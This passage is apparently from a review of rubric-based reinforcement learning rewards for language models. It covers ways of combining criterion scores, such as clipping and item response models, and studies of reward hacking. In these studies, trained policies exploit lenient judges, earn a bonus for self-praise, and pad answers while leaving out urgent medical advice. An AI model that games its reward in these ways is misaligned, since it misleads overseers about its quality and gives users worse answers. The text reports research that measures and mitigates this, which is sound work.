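Fan and colleagues call the average difference in score between passes and failures a criterion's reward gain, $\Delta_k$. They split the difference between the rewards of two responses $i$ and $j$ into three parts:

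$$R_i - R_j = \frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk}) + E_{ij}$$

Here $S_i$ is the number of criteria that response $i$ meets, $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if it meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain. The first part favors the response that meets more criteria. The second part is the effect of unequal gains. The remainder, $E_{ij}$, includes effects such as noise in individual scores. In the example, the parts are 5.6, −8.9 and 0, so the unequal gains reverse the order.

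Fan and colleagues used Mistral-7B to judge responses in PointRubric, Xie and colleagues' dataset of four responses per question and six criteria per response. The better response in each pair was the one that met more criteria according to GPT-4o. In a human audit by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with people's about 91% of the time. Mistral's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when unequal gains favored the better response, but only 86.4% when they favored the worse one.

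Giving every criterion the same gain made the rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale the scores this way, the share of questions with all responses in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling a criterion with a small gain also magnifies its noise. Converting the scores to yes or no reduced the share to 31.4%, largely because this measure counts a tie between unequal responses as an error.

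Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores. For each group of responses, they divide all the scores into a low and a high cluster, take the median of each, and clip scores to the range between the two medians. In the example, an upper limit of 10 would reduce D's only pass to 10. C's average would remain 6.7 and D's would fall to 3.3, restoring the correct order. On PointRubric, clipping raised the share of perfectly ordered questions only from 75.3% to 77.2%.

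The effect on training was larger. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each. They changed only how they transformed the scores, keeping the judge, criteria and weights the same. The untrained model scored 43.3 on WritingBench, a test of writing quality. The trained models averaged 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with the judge's probability of yes and 52.2 with clipped scores. Each average covers three training runs, with a standard deviation below half a point. This is unusually direct evidence that the method of combining scores matters. Fan and colleagues didn't train a model on plain yes-or-no verdicts, so the experiment can't show how much ties would have hurt the policy.

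### Equal points, unequal evidence

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the weighted sum altogether. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Yazdani and colleagues treat each criterion as a test question and estimate the response's overall quality $z$. The chance of passing criterion $j$ is

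$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination $a_j$ measures how sharply that chance rises with quality. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts, given a prior assumption that most responses are close to average:

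$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \Big[\sum_j \log \Pr(c_j \mid z) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big]$$

Here $c_j$ is the verdict on criterion $j$, and $\sigma^2$ is the assumed variance of quality.

Suppose a rubric has two criteria worth one point each. Naming Earth's tilt has difficulty 0, so an average response passes half the time. Explaining why the seasons are reversed in the south has difficulty 2, so an average response passes only about 2% of the time. One response passes only the easy criterion and another passes only the hard one. Both get half the points, but with $a_j = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the estimated quality is 0.43 for the first and 0.62 for the second, so GRPO can distinguish them.

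In the example, the response with the higher reward never names the main cause of the seasons, the tilt of Earth's axis. The developer loses the ability to make the tilt count for more by raising its weight, because the method ignores the points in the rubric and treats each verdict as evidence of a single underlying quality. Yazdani and colleagues limit the method to rubrics whose criteria all improve with the same quality. It would be a poor fit for rewards like those of Wu and colleagues, where relevance and completeness conflicted.

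It is also unclear whether the extra distinctions reflect real differences in quality. With a logistic curve instead of the normal one, the two responses in the example tie again. Yazdani and colleagues also tested whether the method could predict a hidden verdict from a response's other verdicts. It did better than a simple average of the other verdicts when predictions for all criteria were pooled, because it accounted for how hard each criterion was. But the two did equally well at predicting which responses would pass a given criterion, with a ROC-AUC of 65.8%.

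During training, a small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the criterion's text, and is updated on new verdicts. Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets with GPT-5.5 as the judge. On average, the share of criteria it met was 1.7 percentage points higher than that of a policy trained on rubric points. On the medical and science datasets, the advantage was largest on harder criteria, and the responses were shorter. The average difference was close to zero for two other policies, Qwen3.5-2B (−0.2 points) and Llama-3.1-8B (+0.1 points).

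Each condition had only one training run, and the confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between runs. The 1.7-point gain could therefore be partly luck. When the researchers set difficulties from observed pass rates instead of predicting them from text, the average score was within about 0.2 points of ordinary GRPO's. Any gain therefore seems to come more from the network's predictions than from the formula.

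### Judging only the informative criteria

Estimates of difficulty can also reduce the number of separate verdicts needed. A verdict reveals little about a response's quality if the response was almost certain to pass or fail. In the example, a verdict on an average response carries Fisher information of 0.64 for the easy criterion and 0.13 for the hard one. Yazdani and colleagues add up this information over all the responses in a group, judge the responses on the criterion with the highest total, update the quality estimates and repeat.

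With half the criteria judged this way, the policy's average score was within 0.1 points of its score under ordinary GRPO with every criterion judged. Judging took about half as long, and each training step on the medical and science data took 24% to 29% less time.

| Reward | Criteria judged | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric points | all | 73.4% |
| Rubric points | half, at random | 71.1% |
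| Item response model | all | 74.6% |
| Item response model | half, at random | 73.0% |
| Item response model | half, chosen adaptively | about 73.4% |

All the item response results in the table use a fixed version of the network, which scored 0.5 points lower than the version that kept learning. Choosing criteria adaptively scored only about 0.4 points higher than choosing them at random, a small difference for results from single training runs. The item response method scored about 1.2 points lower when it skipped half the criteria than when it judged all of them, but only 0.3 points lower when it judged 80%.

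Another way to save compute is to get verdicts from smaller models. Xie and colleagues compared ways of doing this on science questions, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. When the models wrote out their verdicts, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 0.443 and an 8-billion-parameter model had 0.609. Using a linear classifier to read the smaller model's verdicts from its internal states raised its score to 0.835. This improvement probably explains why the smaller judge trained the better policy in their experiment. However, training the classifier required roughly 15,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts.

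## When rubric scores rise and answers get worse

A rubric reward is useful only if a higher reward means a better answer. Training makes anything that earns reward more common, whether or not the developer wanted it, so the reward can rise while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. This is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes. The judge may credit criteria that a response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out qualities that matter, so that even a perfect judge would reward worse answers.

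### A judge that gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses on the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Any gap between the judge's scores and theirs therefore comes from the judging, not the rubric.

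With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score leveled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share, by weight, of the criteria the policy had just begun to receive credit for were rejected by all three panel models. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini about as much as the smaller one did.

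On ordinary answers, GPT-4o-mini scored only four to six points lower than GPT-OSS-120B on macro-F1, a measure of agreement with medical and science experts. Training can turn a modest difference in average accuracy into a large one, because it favors the responses that the judge gets wrong. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved.

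The researchers classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements, in 35% the judge credited something the response never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a vague match. As an example of the first type, a criterion might require an answer to say that Earth's tilt, not its distance from the Sun, causes the seasons, and the judge might credit an answer that mentions only the tilt. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges. Writing each requirement as a separate criterion should prevent some of these errors.

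In a more controlled experiment, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave the judge a known bias by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. Its HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 when it trained without a bonus, but fell to 36.1 when self-praise earned one. The model found a shortcut sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting a bonus for certain words around step 116, but didn't begin exploiting one for self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, until around step 478. The researchers counted any score above 0.5 as success on the task, so the bonus was large, and a subtler bias might do less damage.

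### A good judge and an incomplete rubric

To test for the second cause, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without it. Both comparisons produced a clear winner on 432 of 500 prompts. Of these, the panel preferred the trained model on 373 when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 355 when it didn't.

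The panel also rated the answers without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The last two columns of the table give ratings of the same two models on HealthBench.

| Quality | Medical prompts, untrained | Medical prompts, trained | HealthBench, untrained | HealthBench, trained |
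|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

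Longer answers contained more claims and more errors, but the proportion of wrong claims hardly changed when the policy met more presence criteria on a given prompt. The panel scored factual correctness by counting errors, so a longer answer can score lower even if each claim is as reliable as before. The panel's instructions also favored a short, accurate answer over a long list with several mistakes. The comparison without the rubric therefore still depended on specific criteria. A reader who wants a thorough answer might not agree that quality fell by a full point, though the loss of conciseness is harder to dispute.

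A stronger judge helps here too. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even a stronger judge can't penalize faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

Benchmarks with rubrics can miss the same faults. With the weaker judge, the problem did show up in the policy's HealthBench score, which rose from 21.4% to 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%. With the stronger judge, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that, although the panel rated the trained model's HealthBench answers lower overall than the untrained model's. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding faults, more than the training rubrics do, which may be why overall quality fell less there. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each setup only once and didn't test whether changing the mix of criteria would prevent the decline.

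### Easy points in place of a missed decision

Even a rubric that includes the most important criterion can give a high score to an answer that fails it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes this to the weighted sum, which lets points from easy criteria make up for failing a hard one.

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and a rubric gives three points for saying that a baby under three months old needs urgent medical care. It gives one point each for asking the baby's age, listing warning signs, and mentioning fluids, light clothing, rest and a thermometer. A careful reply gives the urgent advice, asks the age and lists the warning signs, which earns $5/9 = 0.56$. A padded reply leaves out the urgent advice but includes all six one-point items, which earns $6/9 = 0.67$, so GRPO would train the policy toward the padded reply.

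A developer could group the urgent advice, the age and the warning signs, and award that group's five points only if the reply meets all three criteria. The other four criteria would form a second group. The careful reply would still score 0.56, but the padded one would score only 0.44, from the four points for home care. Points in one group can still make up for points lost in the other, so the way a developer divides the criteria matters.

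The researchers found this incentive in real rubrics before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Rephrasing alone moved the reward by about one point, so the last two edits had essentially no effect.

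### Changing only how the criteria combine

They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, using the same criteria and optimizer each time but combining the criteria in different ways. They measured coverage with HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria and appropriateness with its consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. The table shows averages over three training runs.

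| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate verdicts | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers and new weights each recovered almost none. Reweighting may have failed because when every response to a prompt misses the critical criterion, that criterion's weight has no effect on GRPO. A stronger penalty on drift from the starting model restored appropriateness only by stopping the policy from learning.

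The researchers' own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group of criteria as a single requirement and adds a condition that voids its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It did no better on appropriateness than having the judge read the whole rubric and give one score. Putting all the criteria in one group also gave similar appropriateness, but in about two thirds of the sets of responses, every response then received the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from those sets.

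This is good evidence that compensation causes part of the damage. But grouping changes the judge's task as well as the arithmetic, because the judge gives one verdict on a whole group and may therefore read the criteria differently. Even the best method left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria or giving one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

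Writing a rubric for each prompt doesn't always cause this collapse. In Motwani and colleagues' health experiment, such rubrics improved the score on the consensus criteria. But their training prompts came from HealthBench itself, and they also used a different judge and different criteria, so we can't tell from these two results which difference matters.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly omit some of each prompt's criteria at every training step. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion is rewarded only at the steps that keep that criterion.

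GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers on two other benchmarks every 20 steps. The table shows the highest score Sonnet gave an 8-billion-parameter policy during training and the average score it gave over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, highest | Medicine, late average | Science, highest | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
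| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria raised the late average by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, but didn't stop the decline. In science, even the policy trained on half the criteria fell 16 points from its peak. Training on every criterion and stopping at the best checkpoint would have given a score of 67.5, well above any of the late averages.

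Leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most was also slightly worse, perhaps because this puts more pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Leaving out similar criteria together improved the late scores further in both subjects and at all three model sizes tested.

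The training judge's score doesn't show when to stop training. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a second judge, but only for periodic checks, because it costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to the end of training, or nearly so.

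### Repairing the rubric before training

Another option is to look for gaps in the rubric in advance. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a response that meets every criterion but is still poor. For example, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks under a rubric about the capital of France. Once a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

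Scoring with the repaired rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt. Repair hardly lengthened the rubrics, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. When the attacking model only described possible faults, without writing a response that had them, accuracy was 71.7%. Qwen2.5-7B had a length-adjusted win rate of 33.6% on AlpacaEval when trained on the repaired rubrics, and 30.2% when trained on the direct ones. The researchers didn't track whether rubric scores diverged from response quality during training, so their evidence that repair prevents reward hacking is indirect.

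In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) refine rubrics by having a model identify what separates two excellent responses and add criteria to match. A policy trained with rubrics written from the prompt alone beat a fixed opponent on 21.7% of health questions, and one trained with refined rubrics won 34.4%. Policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while those trained on the refined ones held their scores much longer before declining. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, which removes differences of taste between the rubric writer and the evaluator but leaves open whether other readers would agree with its choices.

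The reason for concentrating on strong answers comes from the formula behind DPO, in which the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If $r$ is the response's percentile as a fraction and $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier for a response at the 95th percentile is $e^{4.5}$ (about 90) times that for a median response. Mistakes among the top responses therefore do the most harm. Yet rubrics written from the prompt alone ranked only 40% of pairs of strong answers correctly, counting ties as errors, and refinement raised this to 48%.

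### Preference models under the same pressure

This also happens without rubrics. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained reward models on preferences from a larger "gold" reward model. As they optimized responses against the smaller models, the gold score rose and then stalled or fell. Later work found the same pattern with DPO.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the true gain can't exceed

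$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. With $p = 1$, the gain is at most $3.9\sigma$ with a thousand comparisons and $5.4\sigma$ with a million, so a thousandfold increase in data raises the limit by only 38%. Once the number of comparisons sets the limit, moving the policy further can't raise it.

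In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gain did grow roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, but for the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well. The labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model rather than from people, so human preferences may not follow the same curve.

GRPO still trains on a single number when the reward comes from a rubric, because the criterion scores are combined into a weighted sum. Some researchers nevertheless see rubrics as a solution to reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking often arises because developers compress complex goals into a single number. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* goes further and concludes that reward models with a single score are bound to fail, partly because they can't separate excellent responses from good ones. Zhang and colleagues'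 rubrics also had trouble with that distinction, and their result about top responses applies to any reward.

The fairest test would train one policy on a rubric and another on a preference model, then compare their true quality after equal amounts of optimization. The medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes close. With the same criteria, optimizer and number of steps, appropriateness fell by 17.4 points when the policy was trained on a holistic score and by 28.1 when it was trained on a weighted sum of separate verdicts, so the separate verdicts were easier to exploit. But the holistic judge had read the rubric, and a preference model trained only on people's choices could have quite different weaknesses.

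### Comparing answers without the rubric

Occasionally comparing answers without the rubric can reveal faults that nobody thought to list, as it did for Mahmoud and colleagues. The comparison is probably most useful when it isn't part of the reward, because the policy then can't learn to exploit it. When the comparison and the rubric give different results, reading the answers may suggest a criterion to add.

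The result can depend heavily on which judge compares the answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges who saw no rubric compared answers from the untrained model with answers from the model trained on the weighted sum. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, the figures were 1% and 90%. No people compared the science answers, so it isn't clear which judge was right.
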